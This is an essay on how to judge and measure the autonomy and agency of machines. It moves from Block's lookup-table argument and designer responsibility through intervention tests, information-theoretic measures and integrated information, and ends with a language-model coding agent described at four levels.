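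Block also suggests that a smaller table with some programming tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott objects that the tricks would have to account for most of the program's performance. A program that stores "Pradeep" in memory and inserts it into later replies doesn't need a branch for every name, but it is more than a table.

### Whether the table is as empty as it looks

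McDermott mainly argues that the table might be intelligent. Suppose that scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. Another program could run the model on every possible conversation and store the results in a table. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott thinks that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table.

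This is a good reply to Block's claim that all of the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, since no programmer would have thought of the pun. It is less convincing for autonomy. If a calculator prints a multiplication table, the paper gives correct products but doesn't multiply. Similarly, the model would have worked out every reply before the conversation began. If an autonomous system has to work out its decisions while it acts, the lookup table isn't autonomous, wherever its entries came from.

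*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises another objection to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This would defend behavioural tests only if the machine's behaviour differed from an intelligent speaker's, and Block designed the machine so that no remark from the judge would reveal a difference.

The dispute matters for morality because Allen and colleagues proposed a *Moral Turing Test*, in which a machine counts as a moral agent if judges who discuss morality with it can't reliably tell it from a person. In *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, Stahl expects current computers to fail because they process data without understanding its meaning. But Block's table would pass without understanding anything. If Stahl is right that moral agents must understand meaning, passing the test is not enough to make a machine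 a moral agent.

### The user's view and the designer's view

An obvious remedy is to look inside the agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to define agency by behaviour and then detect it by behaviour, since behaviour can mislead about the mechanism. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf took a related approach in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008). They accept Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction but distinguish the user's level from the designer's, and they compare agents controlled by unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables.

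If the heating controller follows a fixed rule, its table lists whether to heat at each temperature, and nothing can change an entry. If it has a learned set point, button presses change some entries within limits the designer set. A fully modifiable version could rewrite any entry, including those that determine how it responds to the buttons.

Users may be unable to tell the three controllers apart, especially over a short period, but the designer can see that the first only carries out entries that somebody else fixed. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that the designer's view distinguishes an agent with an unmodifiable table from a human being. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The agent lacks the kind of autonomy that would make its decisions its own, but it may still make internal transitions, because a fixed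 table can include the steps of a clock.

A designer can find an unmodifiable table in the other two agents as well, which is a problem for this argument. Suppose a controller can switch between all sixteen possible heating rules in response to two buttons. There are four temperature readings, three possibilities for the buttons (one, the other or neither) and sixteen current rules, so a fixed table with 4 × 3 × 16 = 192 rows covers everything the controller can do, including every change of rule. Similarly, a program that rewrites its own code runs on a processor with a fixed instruction set. A critic who treats a fixed table as proof that an agent isn't autonomous must therefore explain why we should stop looking for one before we reach the processor.

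Floridi and Sanders can reply that no level of description is privileged. If autonomy is relative to a level, the designer has discovered a fact about another level, and the user was not mistaken.

### What the same test would do to people

If the designer's level shows what an agent is really like, it should also show what people are really like. Suppose a neuroscientist recorded the state of every neuron in a person's brain, the strength of every connection and the laws that govern how they change. When the person learned something, the connections would change but the laws would not. At that level, people are not adaptable, for the same reason that MENACE is not adaptable when its boxes are open.

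People would still be autonomous in the weak sense, because a brain keeps changing even in a dark, silent room, but not in any sense that requires their rules to be changeable at every level of description. If that requirement disqualifies the heating controller, it also disqualifies people, unless they are exempt from fixed physical laws.

Whether someone designed a system's rules seems a poor test of whether the system is autonomous. The test would distinguish the controller, which has a designer, from a person, who doesn't. But it would also distinguish a person's brain from a copy that an engineer made neuron by neuron. The copy would work exactly like the original, so it would be odd to call only one of them autonomous. Block says that if people ever build an intelligent machine, its intelligence will be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did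 much to produce it.

A better test is how the system gets from input to output. Nothing in Block's table compares options or solves problems, whereas even a complete account of a person's neurons would include the processes that do. Block thinks the table lacks a "richness" of information processing, but admits he can't say exactly what that is. This test requires looking inside the system, but it doesn't treat the most detailed level of description as decisive.

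Block also considers the objection that humans might turn out to work like the table. If they did, he says, "intelligence" might simply refer to whatever humans do, and the machine would be intelligent. But psychological research gives overwhelming reason to think that people do not work that way.

Block also has doubts about detailed simulation. A machine that calculated the path of every particle in a philosopher's body could control a robot that behaved exactly like the philosopher. Block thinks the machine would be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. This is hard to reconcile with the neuroscientist's case, where a person can be described in terms of neurons and still be thinking. If the simulation preserves every relation between the philosopher's thoughts, a defender of causal abstraction would say that the higher-level description is also true of the simulation.

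### Who answers for an agent that rewrites itself

Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that the designer "retains strong moral responsibility" even for a learning agent that has a fully modifiable table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, because somebody chose to build a system able to rewrite itself and to release it. Matthias argues instead that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot be morally responsible or liable for what these machines do, because they cannot in principle predict it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

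Responsibility doesn't usually require makers to predict a particular action, which, as Matthias rightly says, they often can't do. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day can't say which fence will burn, but can foresee that something might. A designer can foresee that a trading program free to rewrite its rules may take risks nobody approved, and can test it, limit it or decide not to sell it. The responsibility gap is more real for harms that no reasonable testing would have revealed.

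Neither position settles whether the machine is autonomous. An employer can be liable for what an employee does on the job, even though the employee has a will of their own. Designers may likewise remain responsible for systems that are autonomous in every sense discussed so far.

### Changing what an action does

An observer can also find out where a system's changes come from by intervening from outside, without opening it. The two timer lamps, one driven by the mains and one by a quartz crystal, look the same to someone who checks them every hour. But if an engineer supplies current at sixty cycles a second instead of fifty, the mains-driven dial runs 20% fast and the quartz one keeps time.

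*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to look for agents, which it defines as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, and because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the other side with probability 1 − p. There is cheese on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. The chance that choosing right leads to cheese is

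p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

An experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and sees whether it switches. Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If a cheese-seeking mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

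To test whether a thermostat is an agent, Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing its heater with a device that cools. The thermostat would still turn the device on in a cold room, so they conclude that it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Likewise, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes.

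A system that learns after release can also fail the test, as the heating controller with a learned set point would. People in the cold room would press "too cold", which raises the set point, so the controller would run the cooler at more temperatures. None of its three settings turns the cooler off when the room is cold. A controller that tried all sixteen rules and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints would pass. The test therefore requires a system to change in response to what its actions now achieve, which takes more than adaptability.

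An intervention cannot, however, distinguish a system that works out the new policy from one that has it stored. The mouse can learn of the change only through its inputs. Suppose a mechanical mouse looks up its next move in a table indexed by its last ten trials, recording for each only which way it went and whether it got cheese. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and storing a left or right move for each takes one bit, or 131 kilobytes in total. With suitable entries, this mouse switches sides after a run of failures and passes the test, although it is a small version of Block's machine. Intervening widens the range of behaviour a table would have to cover, which makes the table larger and so less plausible, but the evidence is still behavioural.

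The test can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure labels all their decisions as those of a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, watch without intervening. They compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. If D and A are the probabilities that the device and agent models give to the observed actions, and the two explanations start out equally likely, then

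probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device model, each move depends on what is in front of the triangle and on its last move, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The agent model allows only four possible goals, one per balloon. The scores below are −ln D and −ln A, so a lower score means a better explanation.

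| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if goals may change | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

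For the direct route, the difference of 6.85 means that an agent is about 940 times as likely as a device. For random moves, the method assigns a probability of 0.92 to a device, although neither model explains the path well. The method can only compare its two explanations and cannot reject both.

The last two rows are for the same path. Whether the triangle is better described as an agent depends on whether the observer allows for a change of mind. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

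The evidence that a system is an agent is also limited if "device" covers every possible program. Some programs plan towards goals, so anything an agent does can also be described as the behaviour of a device, though the description is longer because it must include the planner. That extra length limits how strong the evidence for an agent can become, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

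A thermostat is a borderline case for this method, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a much clearer case. It can choose good moves without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Orseau and colleagues therefore say it invites description as an agent even though it is entirely reactive. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the trained network is not an agent, because it would keep pursuing the old kind of victory if the rules changed.

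The two methods give different results because they test for different things. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system still responds to the consequences of its actions, while Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal concisely describes what it has done. Kenton and colleagues object that the second approach can mistake an accidental success, like the rock in the pipe, for an agent, and that it has little evidence to use when a system makes only one simple choice. Neither method measures internal transitions. A frozen network with a clock would have them, while a mouse that moved only when prodded might have none between prods if the description recorded only its moves.

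### How much of a goal is in the observer

More recent work treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a system by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always makes the single best move towards the cheese scores highest.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores are not objective and show only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so nobody can tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese or just wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero when a system can't affect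 the supposed goal, but whether the mouse counts as affecting its meeting with the black hole depends on how someone models the situation.

Intervening helps here, as it does with the broken thermostat that Abel and colleagues describe, because an experimenter can put some cheese back and watch what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that separates what a system wants from what it can do. The method estimates what the system can do in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve given those abilities. By this method, a stone's failure to move towards cheese doesn't show that it is reluctant to seek it, because staying put is the best a stone can do.

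Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread or feed the mouse beforehand, and each test rules out some of these possible goals. But there are always others, such as cheese only on weekdays, and no finite series of tests can rule them all out. The observer chooses which goals to consider and how finely to distinguish them, but does not choose which ones the tests rule out.

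A second mouse makes even this harder. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be wondering the same about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several agents, instead of assuming that each agent has a fixed internal goal.

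Virgo and colleagues distinguish the physical changes in an agent and its environment, which experiments can test, from the agent's goal, which the observer adds. The goal is part of a specification if the observer designed the robot, or a hypothesis about evolutionary history if the observer is a biologist studying an animal. A designer can look up the specification, but a biologist who says that a mouse evolved to seek fat, not cheese, is making a claim about its ancestors that can't be settled by watching one mouse in a maze.

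## Measuring autonomy, and finding the level at which it is greatest

Someone who only watches an agent, or disturbs it from outside, can't tell whether it works out a decision or retrieves a stored one. Several researchers have instead tried to calculate autonomy from a record of a system's internal states. If the amount of autonomy differs between levels of description, it might be greatest at one of them. That would be the natural level at which to judge the agent, and nobody would have to choose a level to suit a purpose.

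### What a system's own past adds

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, ask how much a system's current state tells us about its next state if we already know the history of its environment. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(a | b) is the average uncertainty about a that remains for someone who knows b. Their measure is

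autonomy = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment, current state)

where "environment" stands for its last m states, and the observer chooses m.

A device with two states, 0 and 1, copies an outside signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each tick. Someone who knows the signal also knows the device's next state, so both terms are 0 and so is the autonomy. A second device ignores the signal and alternates between 0 and 1. Someone who knows only the signal has 1 bit of uncertainty about this device's next state, and learning its current state removes that uncertainty. The autonomy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a two-state device can have.

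If the copying device receives an alternating signal, it alternates too, and an observer who hasn't recorded the signal will give it the same score as the second device, 1 bit. Including the signal in the environment reduces the score to 0, much as the mains-driven lamp stops being autonomous once somebody records the current. If the signal instead changes on nine ticks in ten, at random, including it reduces the score from 0.53 bits to 0.

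Recording a hidden cause can also raise the score. An example is the device that flips its state whenever a pulse arrives, with pulses arriving at random on half of the ticks. If the observer leaves out the pulses, the current state does not help predict the next one, and the score is 0. If the observer records them, the current state and the pulse together determine the next state, and the score is 1 bit. Defining autonomy as internal transition gives the opposite answer in both cases, because the device seems to change by itself only when the pulses are left out.

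The table compares six devices, assuming that the observer doesn't know how each one started.

| Device | Score without the signal | Score with the signal | Changes by itself when the signal is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random signal | 0 | 0 | No |
| Copies an alternating signal | 1 | 0 | No |
| Alternates and ignores the signal | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Flips at each random pulse | 0 | 1 | No |
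| Keeps its first state for ever | 1 | 1 | No |
| Tosses a coin inside itself | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The last two columns disagree for the bottom three devices. A jammed switch gets the maximum score because its present state completely determines its future, even though it never does anything. The device with an internal coin changes without input but scores zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. So the measure captures self-determination, which is different from changing without input.

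The flipping device illustrates a problem that Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge. The device's state and the pulse determine what happens next only in combination, so the result can't be attributed to either alone. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) call such cases complementary, or synergistic, in *The Information Theory of Individuality*.

Another problem arises when a system affects its environment. Suppose the alternating device also controls a lamp that shows its current state, and the observer counts the lamp as environment. The lamp is enough to predict the device's next state, so the score falls to 0, even though the device controls the lamp and not the other way round. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and using only the information that one state of the system carries about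 the next, which gives 1 bit here. If influence runs both ways, the observer can't tell from the record alone what caused what, so they define a causal version for an observer who knows how the parts interact. Switching the lamp by hand, for example, would show that it has no effect on the device. The causal version still doesn't solve the problem of synergy.

### Predicting with and without the past

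Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, uses errors of prediction instead of bits. The method adapts *Granger causality*, in which one series of measurements "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. An analyst predicts the system's next state first from the environment's past alone, and then from the environment's past together with the system's own. The score, called *G-autonomy*, is

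ln(size of the errors without the system's past ÷ size of the errors with it)

where the size is the variance of the errors. If the system's own past reduces the variance from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it makes no difference, the score is 0. In a later paper, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth reports that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predation.

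The method is easy to apply to ordinary measurements, but *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, objects that Granger causality is not strictly causal and that the result depends on the type of regression. For example, a linear regression on the flipping device finds no relation between the device's next state and either its current state or the pulses, so its G-autonomy is 0 even when the analyst has recorded everything. If the analyst adds the product of state and pulse to the regression, the predictions become perfect and its G-autonomy is infinite.

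*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) extends the measure to groups of variables. Suppose one element of a network is G-autonomous and we add an exact duplicate of it. If the duplicate counts as part of the background, the first element's own past no longer improves the prediction of its future, so its score drops to 0. The pair is still autonomous, so by this measure a whole can be autonomous when neither part is. In this example the reason is duplication, which doesn't show that the pair has an ability its members lack.

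### Ninety-seven agents that finished the course

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many such measures on simulated agents similar to those that evolved to catch blocks. Each agent had four or five sensors, up to four hidden elements and three motors. It had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. The symbols' meanings were fixed in one task and changed from trial to trial in the other two, where an agent could do well by working out which symbol meant left and remembering it. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from the end of each run.

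| Turn symbols | Generations | Agents that completed every path | Hidden elements in use, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50,000 | 50 of 50 | 1.9 |
| Two, with changing meanings | 150,000 | 31 of 50 | 3.4 |
| Four, with changing meanings | 150,000 | 16 of 50 | 3.4 |

The comparison covers the 97 agents that completed every path. On the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, with four past sensor readings as the environment, agents scored close to 0 in the first task and about 1 bit in the other two. Scores hardly differed between agents that had evolved for the same task. On the causal version, scores varied considerably within each task. This version is based on how a network would respond if an experimenter put it into each of its possible states, including those it never enters during the task. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70.

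Another measure, which estimates how much the hidden elements contribute to the direct causes of an agent's movements, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent from the first task scored high on it but low on causal self-determination, while another from the same task scored low on it and intermediate on self-determination. Albantakis concludes that the measures capture separate aspects of autonomy, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in how autonomous they are.

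The experiment supports that second conclusion less directly than it seems to. The 97 agents were equally successful at completing paths, but they did not all behave the same way. Some relied on different sensors, and two in the third task ignored the turn symbols completely. Their scores could therefore differ partly because they behaved differently. But for measures that depend on loops in a network, the conclusion also has a purely mathematical basis. If a network with loops runs for a fixed number of steps, a longer chain of elements without loops can give the same outputs.

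Measured autonomy also depends on how much of the environment's history is included. The 1 bit in the harder tasks is probably the meaning of the turn symbols, which an agent has learned from its surroundings. If the history went back far enough to include that learning, the bit might disappear. Likewise, the heating controller's set point adds to its autonomy only if the history leaves out some of the button presses. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. That seems right, but it means that the choice of m isn't just technical, since a long enough history can remove credit for everything a system has learned.

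### Whether a coarse description needs the details

The measures described so far compare a system with its environment. To compare two levels, researchers replace the environment with a detailed description of the same system. This measures the autonomy *of* a level, as with the gas laws, not how autonomous the system is at that level.

Barrett, Barnett and Seth call a high-level variable *causally independent* to the extent that low-level details don't improve predictions of its future from its past. Suppose a dial cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Someone who records only whether each number is odd or even can predict the next reading perfectly, without knowing the exact number. If they instead record only whether it is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), they can't predict the next reading from the current one, and learning the exact number adds 1 bit. Barrett, Barnett and Seth suggest finding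 useful high-level variables by searching for those to which the details add least. The search needs some restriction, however, because the details also add nothing to predictions of a variable that never changes.

Seth's related notion of *G-emergence* requires a high-level variable to be autonomous from its low-level causes and also to depend on them. Seth applied it to simulated flocking, where, according to the survey, the flock's centre of mass also helped to predict the individual birds. But the centre of mass can be calculated from the birds' positions, so an ideal predictor with a complete record of them would gain nothing from being given it separately. A positive autonomy score must then come from an incomplete record or an imperfect prediction method.

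*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) refines Seth's criterion by separating information that only the high-level variable provides from information that it provides jointly with the details. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) finds that the centre of mass of a group of random walkers counts as emergent by this refined criterion. It concludes that a positive score can reflect autonomous motion without any higher-order mechanism, and that the size of the score does not indicate how much emergence or autonomy there is. Comparing scores across levels is therefore a poor way to find the level with the most autonomy.

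Erik Hoel and colleagues compare the levels directly using a measure called *effective information*. To calculate it, we imagine setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much the next state depends on the state we set. Suppose a device has four states. State 4 always stays as it is, while states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three with equal probability. The device's effective information is 0.81 bits. A coarser description that merges states 1, 2 and 3 has two states, each of which always stays as it is, and its effective information is higher, at 1 bit.

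However, merging the states also changed the experiment, because State 4 receives a quarter of the trials in the detailed version and half in the coarse one. If it receives half of the trials in both, the detailed version also gives 1 bit, so the coarse version's advantage in this example comes from the rule for choosing trials.

### Integrated information and the macro agent

In integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed as a theory of consciousness, a coarse level of description can also score higher than a finer one. The theory's main quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. To calculate it, one considers every way to divide the system in two and block the influence of one side on the other. Φ is the difference made by the cut that changes the system least. If signals run only one way through a system, some cut makes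 no difference and Φ is 0.

In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) calculated Φ for simple systems at different scales. They grouped elements into *black boxes*, each covering one or more elements over one or more time steps, and described each box only by its inputs and outputs. A system of boxes can have a higher Φ than the elements inside them, because the boxes may share more inputs and outputs with one another than the individual elements do.

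Albantakis and colleagues later applied this method to a simulated agent of 72 logic gates. They grouped the gates into seven boxes: two sensors, two motors and three internal boxes called A, B and C. The internal boxes contain 43 gates between them.

| Description of the agent's interior | Φ | Average integration of each mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 43 gates | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| Three boxes | 0.213 | 0.27 |

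The least damaging cut severs a connection inside box B. In the detailed description, this cut affects only the two gates the connection joins. In the coarse description, it also changes how A and C constrain B, so it does more damage. Albantakis and colleagues used the same set of cuts for both descriptions, since otherwise they could have raised Φ just by hiding weak connections inside a box. They conclude that the three boxes are more autonomous than the gates that make them up.

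They also traced what caused the agent to move left, which it does when one motor is on and the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause, but the combination has no further cause. At the level of boxes, the combination has a cause of its own, with a strength of 0.35 bits. Because the agent's gates follow fixed, deterministic rules, this result fits better with the view that autonomy can arise from parts that have none than with the view that it requires self-governing parts.

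The theory also has an *exclusion* principle, under which only the set of elements with the highest Φ can be conscious among all the sets that overlap, at every scale. If the same principle applied to autonomy, a system whose Φ peaked at a high level would not be autonomous at any lower level, and its parts would not be autonomous either. All three versions of the downward requirement would be false of such a system. Beer's viable systems inside viable systems would be impossible, and parts would always lose autonomy as the whole gained it, which Moreno and colleagues describe only as a tendency.

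The measurements alone don't show that a system has autonomy at only one level, and Albantakis and colleagues don't claim this in their account of the agent. They say that the boxes are *more* autonomous than the gates, and that both descriptions mark a boundary between the agent and its environment. Marshall and colleagues likewise treat local peaks of Φ as natural levels for scientists to study, which doesn't imply that only one level has autonomy.

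### Objections to looking for a peak

Albantakis and colleagues showed that one coarse description, the macro agent, has a higher Φ than one detailed description. They chose one way to group the gates, and they accept that other groupings, or a smaller set of gates, might give a higher Φ still. Finding the level with the highest Φ would require comparing all the possible levels.

Such a comparison soon becomes impractical. The standard software couldn't calculate Φ exhaustively for 43 gates, so Albantakis and colleagues had to rely on the agent's fairly separate modules. Forty-three gates form about 8.8 trillion subsets, each of which could be a mechanism, although the sparse wiring rules out most of them. The number of possible groupings grows even faster. Twenty elements can form boxes in about 52 trillion ways, not counting the choice of how many time steps a box should cover.

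The theory's foundations are also disputed. It starts from axioms about conscious experience, for instance that an experience is unified and has definite borders, and turns them into requirements on physical systems. Critics doubt that all the axioms are self-evident and that these requirements follow from them. Even if one experience can't overlap with another, the same may not hold for autonomy, since a firm and its employees can both make decisions about their own affairs. Exclusion also has the strange implication that an agent could lose its autonomy while behaving exactly as before, if rewiring a few gates inside a box raised Φ at the lower level above that of the whole agent.

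Behaviour can't settle the dispute, because a chain of gates without loops can reproduce what the agent does over any fixed period and still have a Φ of 0. But even if autonomy depends on how a system works, Φ may not be the right way to measure that.

### A condition that an agent has to meet

Brett Kagan and colleagues have a more modest aim in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They do not try to measure the amount of agency. They propose a condition that any agent must meet, based on how a system transforms its input, and divide systems into three classes:

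- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states that store some of the past, but their rule for transforming input is fixed.
- Class III systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

If T is the current rule, a Class III system outputs T(input), apart from random noise. It then replaces T with a new rule, G(T, output), so its earlier outputs affect how it responds to later inputs. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents.

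They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices. The first is a thermostatic switch. The second is an ideal *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has previously received. The third is a "memristive bioreceptor", a memristor that also slowly adjusts the strength and offset of its input, as a sensory receptor adapts to a steady stimulus. They fed each device a repeating signal and compared its output with its input.

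| Device | Class | Output plotted against input | Delay behind the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | I | No loop | None |
| Ideal memristor | II | A loop that repeats exactly | Small and constant |
| Memristive bioreceptor | III | A loop that gradually shifts | Small but growing |

A loop is evidence of memory, because the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. If the loop shifts while the input repeats, the way the device responds to its input is changing too.

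Another of their tests is less convincing. They raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and measured how strongly each device responded in successive four-second windows. The bioreceptor's response grew, while the ideal memristor's settled at a constant level. But a fixed rule can also produce a changing response when the frequency changes. A simple low-pass filter, which Kagan and colleagues put in Class II, lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. If its cut-off is one cycle a second, its measured response would fall from 0.99 to 0.01 in this test, although the filter itself would not have changed. The shifting loop and the growing delay are better evidence of adaptation, because the input frequency stayed the same.

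The simulated thermostat is also unusual. It switches on and off on a regular schedule, regardless of its input, so it resembles the timer lamp more than a device that responds to temperature.

Kagan and colleagues don't claim that their condition is sufficient. The bioreceptor, for example, meets it, but its adjustments only keep its internal activity near preset values, and the researchers say explicitly that it doesn't learn. Many definitions of agency also require goals, a model of one's own activity or some sense of owning one's decisions, and a system can change its rules without any of these. Kagan and colleagues call adaptivity a minimal expression of agency at most, and add that moral status would require conscious agency.

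It is harder to tell whether the condition is necessary, because the boundary between Classes II and III depends on the level of description. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, on the grounds that agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But the bioreceptor's strength and offset settings change according to fixed equations, so an observer who records these settings, like the beads in MENACE's boxes, as part of the system's state will put the bioreceptor in Class II.

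## Language-model agents described at four levels

A language-model agent keeps much of what it learns as ordinary text. So, as with the bioreceptor, whether it changes its rules or only its state depends on what an observer records. One example is Cursor's coding agent, which can run on Composer 2.5, a model released in 2026. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to find out why a shop's invoices show the wrong tax and fix the program. The agent searches the project, reads several files, edits one and runs the tests. One test now fails, so it edits a second file before reporting back.

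### One repair, described four times

An observer who treats the agent as a worker records the programmer's messages, the agent's replies and the stage of the work, such as searching, editing or testing. The worker is interactive, and it is autonomous because it moves from stage to stage without a new message. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy similarly, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The worker is also adaptable if it keeps notes. Suppose the programmer explains that the tests need a special command, and the agent uses it a week later in a new conversation. An observer who doesn't see the notes will find that the agent's rule has changed.

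The same agent can also be described as a loop. A program sends the model its *context*, all the text the model has to work with at that moment, and the model returns more text. If this text contains a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back. If the observer records the context, the commands, their results and the notes, then running a test is output and its result is input. But the loop changes state without input or output when the model writes a plan into the context, so it is autonomous if the model counts as part of it. If the boundary encloses only the program on the programmer's computer, all text from the model is input. The loop isn't adaptable while the model stays fixed, because the notes are part of the loop's state, like MENACE's beads.

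The network inside the loop computes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, uses 32 billion of them for each token and accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input. Each token takes roughly 64 billion multiplications and additions. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat 20,000 times if the agent writes 20,000 tokens during the repair.

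An observer who records only the text going in and the token coming out will find the network interactive but not autonomous or adaptable, because it does nothing until it receives text and is unchanged afterwards. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the network to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

The hardware is interactive, and it is autonomous because its clocks keep running between inputs. It isn't adaptable, because its circuits follow fixed rules. The weights and the notes are both contents of its memory, so changing them doesn't change those rules.

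| Level | What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Messages and the stage of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps notes |
| Loop | Context, commands, results and notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Text in, one token out | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware | Signals, clocks and contents of memory | Yes | Yes | No |

These answers assume fixed weights, and two of them change if stored text counts as part of the state. The worker no longer counts as adaptable if the observer records its notes. The network on its own isn't autonomous, because the text it extends lies outside it. It becomes autonomous if the boundary also encloses the text produced so far, because each pass then lengthens that text without any input.

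If the network is the next level below the loop, the agent is a counterexample to the "next level" version of the downward requirement. The agent is consistent with the "some level" version because its hardware has a clock, but that clock also ticks when the server has nothing to do. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the hardware's operations do not depend on what it is processing, or on whether it is processing anything. This version can't help distinguish genuine from apparent autonomy, because any computer that is switched on meets it.

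### What changes while the agent is in use

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a compact description of learning in such agents. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for whatever the surrounding software keeps between interactions, and e for new experience. Learning is then an update

(θ, s, e) → (θ′, s′)

and if the weights are frozen it becomes

(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′)

The second case is the usual one. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as largely static, with fixed weights. Their external memory can still grow, and people can read it, edit it or move it to another agent. If a new copy of the invoice agent received the old one's notes, it could use the special test command immediately.

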